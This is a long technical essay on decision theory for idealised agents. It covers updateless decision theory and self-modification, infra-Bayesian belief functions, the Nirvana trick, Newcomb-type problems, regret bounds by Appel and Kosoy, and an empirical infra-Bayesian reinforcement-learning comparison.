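Suppose an agent acts in the morning and the evening, and in the morning it could rewire itself to press a green button that evening. By the fairness assumption, rewiring is worth no more than the best morning action combined with a certainty of pressing green. That combination is worth no more than the best pair of specific actions. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the agent expects at least as much if the evening action is whichever belongs to the best pair. By Action Coordination, UDT 1.0 will pick this action in the evening. The agent is already certain that it will follow UDT 1.0, so learning this would not change its expectations. Some ordinary morning action is therefore at least as good as rewiring.

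The two-button problem shows why the agent needs Action Coordination. If its prior gives a 90% chance of red, UDT 1.0 picks red at each press, although green for both presses is best. An agent that could press green and force its other press to be green would expect $10, compared with $4.50 from pressing red, so it would modify itself.

Demski and colleagues are most critical of the assumption Faith in Joint Argmax. Suppose the agent expects 7 if it presses green in the evening and 5 if it presses red. If it cannot tell which button its evening calculation will pick, it might expect only 6 from "I press whichever button is best", and would rather rewire itself to press green. The assumption rules this out by requiring the agent to expect at least 7 from pressing whichever button is best. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what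 it is. They think the assumption almost violates the principle that an agent should be able to trust decisions it cannot predict.

The proof also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations. Demski and colleagues mention a framework by Paul Christiano and others that handles this without contradiction, but it is not computationally feasible. Logical inductors are computable and also learn accurate beliefs about their own beliefs, which is one reason to try adapting UDT to them. In *Coherent Care*, Demski was still working towards the next theorem and considered it an open question which mathematical truths an updateless agent's prior should include.

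The expected utilities in the theorem all come from the agent's own prior, which the assumptions don't require to be accurate. An agent that wrongly expects to gain nothing by taking ten dollars also expects to gain nothing by rewiring itself to take them. It can therefore be content with a decision rule that makes it take five dollars forever.

Learning would not easily fix this, because most self-modifications are also untaken actions. Demski and colleagues add that an agent cannot fully learn how good a permanent change to itself is, even by making it, because some of the consequences are always still to come.

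## How infra-Bayesianism represents environments that depend on the policy

The proposals so far require an agent to put a sensible probability on everything its policy might affect. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy developed with Diffractor, lets an agent leave some of these probabilities unspecified. The agent then judges each policy by the worst case its beliefs allow.

Kosoy explained the motivation in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan. A Bayesian agent can only use hypotheses it has the computing power to work with, so it is in effect certain that one of these fairly simple hypotheses describes the world exactly. The agent is wrong if the world contains something more complex than itself, such as a predictor that can simulate it. Kosoy therefore regards Newcomb's problem as a special case of the problem of how to act in a world too complex for the agent to describe in full.

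### Sets of probabilities and the worst case

An agent might face an endless sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0 and the odd-numbered bits follow no pattern it could compute. A Bayesian hypothesis must also assign probabilities to the odd bits, and these may be badly wrong. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be the set of all probability distributions in which the even bits are certain to be 0, which leaves the odd bits unconstrained.

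To value an option, the agent calculates its expected utility under each distribution in the set and takes the lowest result. Suppose the agent believes only that the probability of rain is between 30% and 45%. A ticket that pays $1 if it rains is worth 30 cents, and a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry is worth 55 cents. The two tickets together are worth $1, because one of them is sure to pay.

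Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, call whatever picks the worst case "Murphy". Murphy is only a name for the minimum, and if nothing in the world is working against the agent, the agent will do better than the value it calculated.

The agent can hold many hypotheses of this kind, give each an ordinary prior probability, and average their worst-case values, so it does not prepare for every disaster it can imagine. Suppose it gives 95% probability to a hypothesis that makes option A worth 0.8 and option B worth 0.3. It gives the other 5% to a hypothesis that allows anything to happen, including a meteor strike that makes both options worth 0. A is then worth 0.76 and B 0.285. The agent chooses A, as it would have without the meteor, because a hypothesis that makes all options equally bad does not affect the choice.

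In the full theory, each member of a set is a pair (m, b). Here m is a measure, which is like a probability distribution except that its weights need not add up to 1, and b is a fixed amount of utility. For a utility function U, the pair is worth

m(U) + b,

where m(U) is the utility of each outcome multiplied by its weight and added up. The value of the set is the lowest such total. An agent that has not yet observed anything can start with weights that add up to 1 and a constant of 0, but both change when it updates. Kosoy and Diffractor call a set of these pairs an infradistribution if it meets some technical conditions. One condition fixes the scale: the set must have value 0 if every outcome has utility 0, and value 1 if every outcome has utility 1.

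### Belief functions

A belief function assigns a set of such pairs to every policy. If Θ(π) is the set for policy π, the value of the policy is

V(π) = min over (m, b) in Θ(π) of [m(U) + b],

and the agent follows the policy with the highest value.

Dai's second formula, E(u | my policy is π), conditions on the policy, so the agent must assign a nonzero probability to following it. A belief function instead takes the policy as an input and has an output for every policy, whether or not the agent follows it. The agent never needs a probability for its own policy or action, so 0/0 cannot arise, even if the agent knows exactly what it will do.

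One way to get a belief function is to run each policy in every environment in a set and record the results. Different sets of environments can produce the same belief function. Suppose a set contains one environment that always produces outcome 0 and another that always produces outcome 1. We could add a third that produces outcome 0 if the agent takes action 0, and outcome 1 if it takes action 1. Whichever action the agent takes, the third environment behaves like one of the first two, so the set of results for each action stays the same. This is why Diffractor and Kosoy treat belief functions as more fundamental than sets of environments.

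### The Nirvana trick

An ordinary environment responds only to what the agent does, so it cannot directly include a predictor that responds to the agent's policy. Diffractor and Kosoy solve this with the Nirvana trick. For each policy the agent might have, they define a separate environment that presupposes that policy. If the agent ever departs from the presupposed policy, it goes to "Nirvana", a state of unlimited reward.

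Newcomb's problem needs two such environments. In one, the predictor has assumed the agent will take only the closed box and put $1 million in it. In the other, the predictor has assumed the agent will take both boxes and left the closed box empty.

| | Environment presupposes one box | Environment presupposes both boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only the closed box | $1,000,000 | Unlimited | $1,000,000 |
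| Agent takes both boxes | Unlimited | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Taking only the closed box has the better worst case, so the agent does that. Without the trick, the agent would have to allow for taking only the closed box and finding it empty. That policy's worst case would then be $0, compared with $1,000 for taking both boxes, so the agent would take both.

Kosoy pointed out to Filan that the promise of unlimited reward, though strange, is consistent with everything the agent will observe. The predictor is always right, so the agent never sees what happens when a prediction fails. The agent also doesn't try to reach Nirvana, because an outcome with unlimited reward is never the worst case. This holds only if every policy has at least one environment in which it avoids Nirvana.

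The trick also requires deterministic policies. An agent that tossed a coin to choose between one box and two would have a 50% chance of unlimited reward in either environment, so its policy would have unlimited value. Diffractor and Kosoy instead treat randomising as an action, where the agent consults a random number generator in its environment. They consider this an advantage, because real generators can be biased and a predictor may be able to read them.

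A commenter on *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation*, an explanation of the theory, thought that an agent using this trick was just an evidential decision theorist who assigns zero probability to worlds where the predictor is wrong. The reply was that this is correct for Newcomb's problem. But in counterfactual mugging, an evidential decision theorist who has lost the toss refuses to pay, while the infra-Bayesian agent pays.

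More generally, if the agent knows exactly how its environment depends on its policy, each set Θ(π) needs only one probability distribution. The minimum over the set is then the expected utility under that distribution, so the agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility, as UDT 1.1 does. If the agent is unsure which of several policy-dependent environments it is in, it picks the policy whose lowest expected utility across those environments is highest.

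Kosoy and Diffractor proved that this works as long as changing what the policy does in the distant future has little effect on the present. For example, a predictor in a repeated Newcomb's problem can fill the box if it foresees that the agent will take only that box for the next 100 rounds. It cannot make the money depend on the agent doing so forever, because changing what the policy does in the millionth round would then affect the first.

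### The infra-Bayesian update

An agent that judges policies by their worst case can easily come to disagree with its earlier plan when it learns something. Diffractor and Kosoy illustrate this with a fair coin. The agent sees how the coin lands and then says "heads" or "tails". It does not know which of two environments it is in, and has no probabilities for them:

- In the Copy environment, it gets 1 for saying what the coin shows and 0 otherwise.
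- In the Reverse Heads environment, it gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

| Says after heads | Says after tails | Copy | Reverse Heads | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tails" | "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "heads" | "tails" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "heads" | "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | "heads" | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

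The best policy is to always say "tails". Suppose the coin lands heads. If the agent updates each environment separately and ignores the tails branch, saying "heads" earns 1 in Copy and 0 in Reverse Heads, while saying "tails" earns 0 and 1 respectively. Both answers have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

The infra-Bayesian update keeps the missing information in the constant b, which is the tails branch's contribution to expected utility. For an agent that would have said "tails" in that branch, b is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in Copy and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in Reverse Heads. The heads branch had a probability of 0.5 in both environments, so it keeps a weight of 0.5.

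| Says after heads | Copy | Reverse Heads | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "heads" | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

These are the values the same policies had before the toss, so the agent says "tails", as it planned. The full update also rescales the results, but this does not affect which option is best. Kosoy and Diffractor proved that, in general, an agent that updates this way ranks its remaining options as it would have ranked them at the start.

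Kosoy told Filan that, unlike Bayes' rule, this update depends on the agent's utility function and on what it would have done in other branches. If the agent had mistakenly planned to say "heads" after tails, the constants would be 0 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads. After heads, saying "heads" would then have a worst case of 0.25 and saying "tails" a worst case of 0, so the agent should say "heads". To update correctly, the agent has to know its own policy for situations that did not arise.

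The constant also stops improbable hypotheses from controlling the agent's choices. Suppose an agent considers two distributions, one that gave a 50% chance to what it has just observed and another that gave it only 1%. The update leaves them with weights of 0.5 and 0.01. If utilities run from 0 to 1 and there were no constants, the agent's options would be worth at most 0.01 under the second distribution, so it would nearly always supply the worst case. But suppose the agent would have received a utility of 1 if it had observed anything else. The constants are then 0.5 and 0.99. Options are now worth between 0.5 and 1 under the first distribution and between 0.99 and 1 under the second, so the first supplies the worst case for any option worth much less than 1 under it.

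A commenter on the introduction doubted that the agent should defer to its earlier self. Suppose that saying "heads" after heads earned 0.1 in Reverse Heads instead of 0. An agent that has seen heads would then get at least 0.1 by saying "heads" but might get nothing by saying "tails". The infra-Bayesian agent still says "tails", because the policy of always saying "tails" has a worst case of 0.5 and the alternative only 0.3. Kosoy answered that one could equally ask why a Bayesian's beliefs should follow from an earlier, subjective prior. Guarantees in learning theory are stated from the standpoint of the prior, so an algorithm designed to meet them should stay consistent with that prior. Kosoy granted that an agent sometimes has reason to trust its later reasoning more, for instance after running a computation.

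### Causal, pseudocausal and acausal belief functions

The Nirvana trick works only if the agent has some chance of contradicting a false prediction. In XOR blackmail, for example, an agent with a policy of paying might be in an environment that presupposes refusal. The letter then arrives only if there is a disaster, which has a 1% chance, and the agent contradicts the prediction by paying. A 1% chance of unlimited reward has unlimited expected value, so the worst case for a policy of paying is instead the environment in which the blackmailer expects payment. The agent therefore prefers to refuse.

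Kosoy and Diffractor distinguish three kinds of belief function by how outcomes may depend on the policy:

- A **causal** belief function comes from a set of ordinary environments, which respond only to the agent's actions. These environments may include Nirvana.
- A **pseudocausal** belief function has no Nirvana, but meets a further condition. Suppose Θ(π) contains a pair (m, b), and another policy π′ agrees with every history that has positive weight in m. Then Θ(π′) must contain the same pair. The two policies differ only in situations that have probability zero under m, and the condition prevents this difference from ruling out the outcome.
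- An **acausal** belief function also has no Nirvana, but it does not have to meet this condition. What happens may depend on how the agent would respond to a situation that has no chance of arising.

Removing every outcome that involves Nirvana turns a causal belief function into a pseudocausal one, and adding Nirvana in the right places reverses this. The Nirvana trick can therefore represent any pseudocausal problem as a set of ordinary environments. Newcomb's problem, XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging are all pseudocausal.

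### Transparent Newcomb

In Transparent Newcomb, the agent sees what is in both boxes before it chooses. A perfect predictor puts the million in one box if it foresees that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. The agent now has four possible policies, and each has an environment that presupposes it. The two environments that presuppose taking only that box when it is full behave identically here, so they share a column.

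| Agent's policy | Box full | Box empty, presupposes one box when empty | Box empty, presupposes both when empty | Worst case | Result with a perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box either way | $1,000,000 | $0 | Unlimited | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| One if full, both if empty | $1,000,000 | Unlimited | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Both if full, one if empty | Unlimited | $0 | Unlimited | $0 | $0 |
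| Both either way | Unlimited | Unlimited | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

An agent that takes one box if it is full and both if it is empty would actually get the million. But its beliefs include an environment in which the predictor expects it to take both boxes either way. There, the box is empty, and the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000. The prediction about the full box is false, but the agent never sees a full box, so its actions never contradict the prediction. The policy therefore ties with always taking both boxes, and the agent has no reason to prefer the policy that would earn more.

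*Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, a newer treatment that minimises losses instead of maximising utility, finds the same tie. It adds that the agent expects an empty box whichever policy it follows.

Perfect predictors cause this difficulty in some problems but not others. An agent that refuses blackmail accepts a worse result if the threat arrives, so that the threat won't arrive. A false prediction that the agent will give in would bring about the threat, and the agent could then prove the prediction wrong by refusing. In Transparent Newcomb, the agent has to give up $1,000 when the box is full so that the box can be full. A false prediction that the agent will take the $1,000 leaves the box empty, so the agent never gets the chance to prove the prediction wrong.

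It matters which way the environment depends on the policy. Suppose the predictor instead leaves the box empty if it foresees that the agent would take both boxes on seeing it empty. The best policy is then to take one box if it is empty and both if it is full, which earns $1,001,000. The infra-Bayesian agent finds this policy. If the predictor wrongly showed the agent an empty box, the agent would take only that box and contradict the prediction.

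By the strict definition, this variant isn't pseudocausal either. An agent that takes both boxes when the box is empty and one when it is full gets $1,000, but the condition would add an outcome in which it sees a full box and gets a million. This addition is harmless because a better outcome doesn't change the worst case. Kosoy calls such problems effectively pseudocausal. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* therefore uses a looser condition that concerns only the best policies. A problem meets it if there is an optimal policy P such that any policy whose possible outcomes are all consistent with P is also optimal.

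### Giving false predictions a chance to fail

Infra-Bayesianism can handle transparent Newcomb if the predictor sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose that when the predictor expects the agent to take both boxes on seeing the million, it fills the box anyway 1% of the time. An agent that takes only one box on seeing the million can now contradict this prediction, so the environment in which the agent is supposed to take both gives it unlimited expected reward. The worst case for its policy rises to $1 million. The worst case for always taking both boxes is only $11,000, which is 99% of $1,000 plus 1% of $1,001,000.

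The result depends on the size of the reward for a mismatch. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* treats a mismatch as a contradiction that causes no loss, so it is only as good as the best ordinary outcome. With a 1% error rate, the two policies therefore still tie in a single round. If the game repeats, the false prediction can fail in any round, and the chance that it has not yet failed is about 37% after 100 rounds and less than 1% after 500. With enough rounds, taking one box when it is full becomes the better policy, and its worst-case average approaches the result of getting the million every time.

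If the predictor makes no mistakes, the agent can supply the noise itself by tossing a biased coin that occasionally reverses its intention. In the agent's model, the predictor has to guess the intention before the toss, and then decides whether to fill the box based on what the agent will actually do. Suppose it wrongly guesses that the agent intends to take both boxes when the box is full. When the coin reverses the intention, the predictor expects the agent to take one box, so it fills the box. The agent now sees a full box and intends to take only that one, which contradicts the guess. This is a form of exploration, and the agent loses a little whenever the coin makes it do the wrong thing. Its purpose is to give a false prediction some probability of being contradicted, whereas Garrabrant's exploring agent needed trials to find out what an action was worth.

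Kosoy and Diffractor also found a solution without noise. They label each Nirvana outcome that has probability zero as possible or impossible, and count a possible one as unlimited reward, as if its probability were infinitely small instead of zero. An agent that would take only one box when it sees a full box can then disregard the environment that wrongly shows it an empty box. These labels let them represent every acausal belief function as a set of environments. Alternatively, the agent can use the acausal belief function directly. The set for a policy of taking one box when it is full then contains only the outcome where the agent gets the million, but the agent can no longer think of its beliefs as a list of ordinary environments it might be in.

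Kosoy told Filan that adding noise and adding infinitely small probabilities both seemed "a little hacky", and that the second greatly complicates the mathematics. Another response is to accept the limitation. No decision theory can succeed if an environment may punish agents for anything, so testing a decision theory requires some standard for which environments are fair. Kosoy suggested that it might be fair to exclude environments that punish an agent for what it would do in a situation with probability zero, but was not sure.

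### Nirvana as a contradiction

Unlimited reward began as an ad hoc device, but Kosoy and Diffractor later found that it follows from the mathematics. If a hypothesis rules out an event, the set of outcomes that could follow the event is empty, and the minimum of an empty set is infinite by convention. A worst-case evaluation therefore represents a contradiction as Nirvana. If utilities range from 0 to 1, a contradiction has a value of 1.

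This also gives a way to evaluate an action when the agent's beliefs are about the world as a whole, with no input for its own choice. The agent keeps the weight of the histories in which it takes the action, and counts the rest as worth 1. Consider again Demski and Garrabrant's agent, which goes left and thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged it. Let going left be worth 0.4, going right 0.5, and any result that involves a cosmic ray 0. The agent could represent its situation in three ways:

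| Beliefs | Value of left | Value of right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 99.9% chance that it goes left, and a 0.1% chance that a ray makes it go right | 0.4006 | 0.999 | Right |
| Either it goes left, or it goes right and a ray strikes, with no probabilities for the two | 0.4 | 0 | Left |
| It may intend either direction, with no probabilities for the two, and a ray reverses its intention 0.1% of the time | 0.4006 | 0.5005 | Right |

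With the beliefs in the top row, the agent goes right because it was confident that it would not, so 99.9% of the weight counts as a contradiction worth 1. This reasoning avoids the self-fulfilling prophecy, but it is dangerous, because an agent that was confident it would never launch nuclear weapons would have the same reason to launch them.

The agent can avoid this problem by having no probabilities for its own choice, as in the other two rows. Its beliefs then include, for each action, a distribution in which it almost certainly takes that action, and this distribution determines the action's value. But the two rows still lead to opposite choices, because going right brings on a cosmic ray in the middle row and almost never does in the bottom row. The agent has to know which row is true. If it starts with the beliefs in the middle row, it will keep going left and never learn whether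 they are correct.

### Beliefs about policies the agent does not follow

A belief function therefore gives every policy a defined value, but that value may be inaccurate. The Nirvana trick itself relies on the belief that the agent would receive unlimited reward if it contradicted a prediction. This is a belief about untaken actions, and no evidence can correct it. It is harmless because it is optimistic, and taking the minimum discards it.

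Pessimistic beliefs can still keep an agent from taking the better action. Suppose an agent in the five-and-ten problem knows that taking 5 yields 0.5, but has no idea whether taking 10 yields 1 or 0. The worst case for taking 10 is 0, so the agent takes 5. Its beliefs include the truth, and nothing it sees will ever contradict them. A Bayesian agent that considered 1 even slightly more likely than 0 would have taken the 10. Garrabrant's example needed a rich trader to hold down the value of taking 10, but here a lack of knowledge is enough. Requiring belief functions to be causal doesn't help, because the hell in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior responds only to the agent's actions, so a causal belief function can include it.

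Kosoy and Diffractor say that their agent easily solves the five-and-ten problem and also crosses in Troll Bridge. They grant that these results assume the agent already has the right hypothesis, and they find it much more interesting to ask whether the agent could learn one.

Worst-case evaluation makes the agent undervalue what it does not know. A commenter suggested judging policies by their best case instead, with an unlimited penalty for any mismatch, and Kosoy agreed that this would lead to the same choice in Newcomb's problem. An agent using this best-case rule would also take the 10. Kosoy prefers the worst case because it comes with a guarantee that the best case lacks: if the true environment fits the hypothesis, the agent gets at least the value it calculated.

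The agent that takes 5 gets the 0.5 it was guaranteed. To do better, it would need a more informative hypothesis. Suppose it gives probability p to the hypothesis that taking 10 yields 1, and is otherwise ignorant about what taking 10 yields. It then values taking 10 at p, and in a single round it takes 10 only if p is above one half.

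## What infra-Bayesian agents can learn about policies they do not follow

An infra-Bayesian agent that will face the five-and-ten problem many times can have reason to try taking 10 even if it thinks a good result is unlikely, because it can use what it learns from one trial in every later round.

Suppose there are N rounds and the agent cares equally about each. It gives probability p to the hypothesis that taking 10 always yields 1, and otherwise has no idea what taking 10 will yield in any round. Always taking 5 is worth 0.5N. Another policy is to take 10 until it yields less than 1, and to take 5 from then on. This earns N if the first hypothesis is right. Otherwise, the worst case is that the first trial yields 0, which leaves 0.5(N − 1) from the other rounds. The policy that includes a trial is better if

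pN + (1 − p)·0.5(N − 1) > 0.5N,

which holds whenever p is greater than 1/(N + 1). An agent that gives the hypothesis a 1% probability will therefore try taking 10 if it has at least 100 rounds ahead of it.

If p is zero, the agent never takes 10, even over a million rounds. It might lose 0.5 by trying 10, and it would learn nothing about the next round from a good result, because it thinks anything could happen each time. This agent has a value for every policy, but its values for policies that take 10 may stay far too low forever.

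### Regret

Learning theorists measure an agent's success by its regret, which in ordinary reinforcement learning is usually how much worse the agent does than the best policy for the true environment. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, an introduction to the theory, also uses regret, but with a different standard of comparison, because an infra-Bayesian hypothesis does not describe the environment completely.

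Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, consider an agent that chooses an action in each round and then sees an outcome. Each hypothesis gives a set of probability distributions over outcomes for every action. The environment can pick any distribution from the set, and can take into account everything that has happened so far. A hypothesis is true if the environment always stays within its sets, so several can be true at once. Each hypothesis M promises a certain reward per round, namely the worst-case reward of its best action. The regret over T rounds is

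T × (the reward M promises) − (the agent's expected total reward),

calculated for the worst environment in which M is true. A class of hypotheses is learnable if some algorithm keeps the regret against every one of them below a fixed multiple of T^q, for some q less than 1. The average shortfall per round then falls towards zero. For example, if the regret is √T, the average shortfall is 0.1 after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000.

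Suppose the class includes the hypothesis that taking 10 yields 1. If that hypothesis is true, an agent that always takes 5 has a regret of 0.5T, which grows too fast. The agent must therefore test the hypothesis, whatever value it first gave to taking 10. But if the only hypothesis is that taking 10 could yield anything, the guaranteed reward is 0.5. An agent that always takes 5 then has no regret, even if taking 10 would have yielded 1.

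Learning in this sense means getting at least as much reward as any true hypothesis guarantees. Kosoy told Filan that the hypotheses are properties the world might have, and that if the world has one of them, the agent will learn this and exploit it. If no hypothesis in the class guarantees any reward from a policy, the agent need not find out that policy's value.

A stricter standard would compare the agent with whichever action turned out best in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy reject this standard because, in some multi-step problems, any algorithm's regret under it grows exponentially with the number of steps.

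### Irreversible mistakes

No algorithm can learn every class of hypotheses. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors on the first day. According to one hypothesis, the left door leads to a reward of 1 every day and the right door to a reward of 0. The other hypothesis swaps the doors. If the second hypothesis is true, an agent that goes left has a regret of T after T days. Choosing at random gives an expected regret of at least T/2 under one of the hypotheses. The agent learns which hypothesis is true as soon as it goes through a door, but by then it can't switch.

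Such a door is called a trap, and guarantees about learning have to exclude traps. Appel and Kosoy exclude them by requiring each hypothesis to use the same sets of distributions in every round, whatever has happened before. This rules out a hypothesis under which taking 5 is guaranteed to yield 0.5 only until the agent first takes 10.

This does not protect an agent from traps. Suppose that the first time the agent takes 10, it enters the hell of Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, where every later reward is 0. Any true hypothesis must allow a reward of 0 for both actions, so it does not ensure any reward. The agent can have no regret against such a hypothesis, so the guarantee holds trivially even though the agent earns nothing.

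### Where exploration enters

Appel and Kosoy's algorithm estimates what each action would lead to and uses these estimates to choose. The estimates come from a kind of prediction market, somewhat like a logical inductor. Each hypothesis has a bettor that profits if the market's estimates stray from what the hypothesis allows. The market's odds keep the bettors' total wealth constant, so no bettor can go on profiting forever.

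Another bettor profits if the market overestimates rewards. This bettor is necessary because an estimate can be consistent with a true hypothesis and still be too high. For example, if an action yields 0.8, the hypothesis that it yields at least 0.7 is true. An estimate of 0.9 is consistent with that hypothesis but too optimistic.

Like conditional contracts, these bets settle only when the agent takes the action they concern. Appel and Kosoy's bound on the market's errors therefore weights each action by the agent's probability of taking it. If the agent never takes an action, the estimate for it can be as wrong as the rich trader's prices, so the rule for choosing actions has to ensure that the agent tries it.

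The rule chooses a mixture of actions that either earns enough or reveals which hypotheses are wrong. Suppose the market estimates that taking 10 yields 0. One remaining hypothesis predicts the same, and another predicts that taking 10 yields 1. The algorithm calculates how far the agent could fall short of the reward available under these hypotheses, using the least favourable weighting of the two. But it limits the weight on a hypothesis that the agent's actions would soon test. Here, the weight on the hypothesis that predicts 1 can be at most ε² divided by the probability of taking 10, where ε is a small number. The results below are for ε = 0.1.

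| Probability of taking 10 | Maximum weight on the hypothesis that promises 1 | Largest average shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.5 |
| 1% | 100% | 0.505 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.1 |
| 50% | 2% | 0.26 |

The agent does best by taking 10 with probability 10%. If it tried 10 less often, it might miss a reward of 1 for too long, and if it tried 10 more often, it would give up too many sure rewards of 0.5. In this example, the best probability always equals ε, which the algorithm makes smaller when there are more rounds to come. With 1,000 hypotheses, 10,000 rounds and a 1% chance that the bound on the market's errors fails, ε is about 0.035.

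Appel and Kosoy call the lowest achievable shortfall the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient. They prove that the regret is at most

2T·D + α + 2Tδ,

where D is the coefficient for the least favourable estimates, α limits how much the market overestimates rewards in total, and δ is the probability that each of its error bounds fails. If D shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and the market's errors grow slowly enough, the class is learnable. If D shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can learn the class.

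### Which guarantees cover policy-dependent environments

In Appel and Kosoy's framework, an "action" can be a whole policy for one episode. They do not work through an example with a predictor, but their general bound would apply to a repeated counterfactual mugging in which the agent chooses between a policy of paying and a policy of refusing. A hypothesis that describes the predictor correctly predicts an average of $45 for paying. To keep its regret low, the agent must test that prediction and eventually earn about $45 a round, even if its first estimate for paying was very low.

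Appel and Kosoy also prove that regret grows roughly as √T in two more specific settings. In robust linear bandits, each hypothesis restricts the probabilities of outcomes by linear equations. In robust Markov decision processes, each hypothesis gives a set of possible next states and rewards for every state and action. The best earlier bound for these decision processes grew as T^(2/3), so halving the average regret per episode required eight times as many episodes, rather than four times as many. However, the new algorithm is not computationally efficient.

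The proof for decision processes uses hypotheses that recommend one action in each state and place no constraints on what happens after any other action. Every hypothesis in the original class has a substitute of this form, and an agent with low regret against the substitute also has low regret against the original. The agent therefore does not need accurate beliefs about the actions that a hypothesis does not recommend. The theory of bounded inductive rationality uses similar hypotheses, each of which pairs one recommended action with a promised reward.

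Two more theorems concern agents that follow the best infra-Bayesian policy under a prior. The table compares the theorems' assumptions with those of Appel and Kosoy.

| Guarantee | Main assumptions | Environments covered |
|---|---|---|
| General regret bound (Appel and Kosoy) | Some hypothesis in the class is true in every round, and the estimates are good enough | Ordinary ones, and policy-dependent ones that respond to the policy chosen in that round |
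| Bound for robust linear bandits (Appel and Kosoy) | Finitely many actions and outcomes, and hypotheses of the linear form | The same, if the "actions" are policies |
| Bound for robust decision processes (Appel and Kosoy) | Finitely many states and actions, episodes of fixed length, and limited total reward | Hypotheses describe only ordinary environments |
| An optimal agent learns any learnable class | Every hypothesis has positive prior probability, and the agent cares enough about the distant future | Sets of ordinary environments |
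| An optimal agent does as well as possible in repeated Newcomb-type problems | The agent already has the correct hypothesis, and the problem is pseudocausal | Policy-dependent |

The last theorem, which relies on a version of the Nirvana trick, implies that a learning agent whose class includes the right hypothesis must eventually take only the closed box in a repeated Newcomb's problem to avoid high regret. The theorem does not explain how the agent finds that hypothesis.

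The general bound is much less useful if the environment responds to the agent's habits rather than to its policy in the current round. In Garrabrant's version of Newcomb's problem, the bound has the same limitation as Oesterheld and colleagues' theorem. A hypothesis that is true in every round can guarantee no more than 0.010, so an agent that settles on 10 has no regret. The agent could do better if each "action" were a habit that lasted long enough for the market to learn it, but someone would have to define the actions that way.

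### An infra-Bayesian agent in practice

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. The agent's beliefs are a set of pairs, each a measure and a constant, as in the general theory. Such a set is usually infinite, but only its corner points can affect the worst case, so the agent stores just those. In each round, it calculates the worst-case value of every policy on a finite list, picks the policy with the highest, draws an action from that policy and updates on the result. When Aryal and colleagues gave the agent a single measure, which leaves no worst case to consider, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent on four test problems.

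In the first comparison, the agent repeatedly chose between two arms that each gave a reward of 1 or 0. The probability of getting a 1 was between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. An unknown process could change these probabilities at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose arm 2, which guaranteed an average reward of at least 0.4. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that were each certain of one particular pair of probabilities, and some of these agents chose arm 1.

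Regret here is the reward an agent loses per step by not choosing the better arm. The infra-Bayesian agent chooses arm 2 and can lose up to 0.3, which happens if arm 1 yields 0.7 and arm 2 yields 0.4. An agent that always chooses arm 1 can lose up to 0.5, which happens if arm 1 yields 0.3 and arm 2 yields 0.8. But Aryal and colleagues note that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the allowed probabilities would also have chosen arm 2. The comparison is therefore with Bayesian agents whose priors are badly chosen, and does not show that Bayesian agents do worse in general.

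The infra-Bayesian agent would stay with arm 2 even if arm 1 gave a higher reward every time. Aryal and colleagues consider this correct, because an adversary could make arm 1 look attractive and then lower its reward once the agent switched. The agent's regret can therefore grow in proportion to the number of steps. By Appel and Kosoy's standard it has no regret, since its only hypothesis guaranteed 0.4. If it had also considered the hypothesis that arm 1 always gives at least 0.7, it would have had to try arm 1 to meet that standard.

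The second comparison does involve learning. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In a risky world, the arm that gives the reward more often also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to whether the world is risky. Each Bayesian agent starts with either a 99% or a 1% probability that it is.

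| Chance that the world is risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoids the large losses of a Bayesian agent with the wrong prior, but does no better than one with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution leads to high regret. Choosing the worse arm in a safe world loses 0.4 per step, so a median regret of 39.6 means that the agent chose the worse arm 99 times, apparently in runs of 100 steps. It would have to keep using the better arm to learn that it was safe, but it avoids that arm because of the worst case. This is the untaken-action problem, and it leaves the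 agent with about 100 times the regret of the well-informed Bayesian agent.

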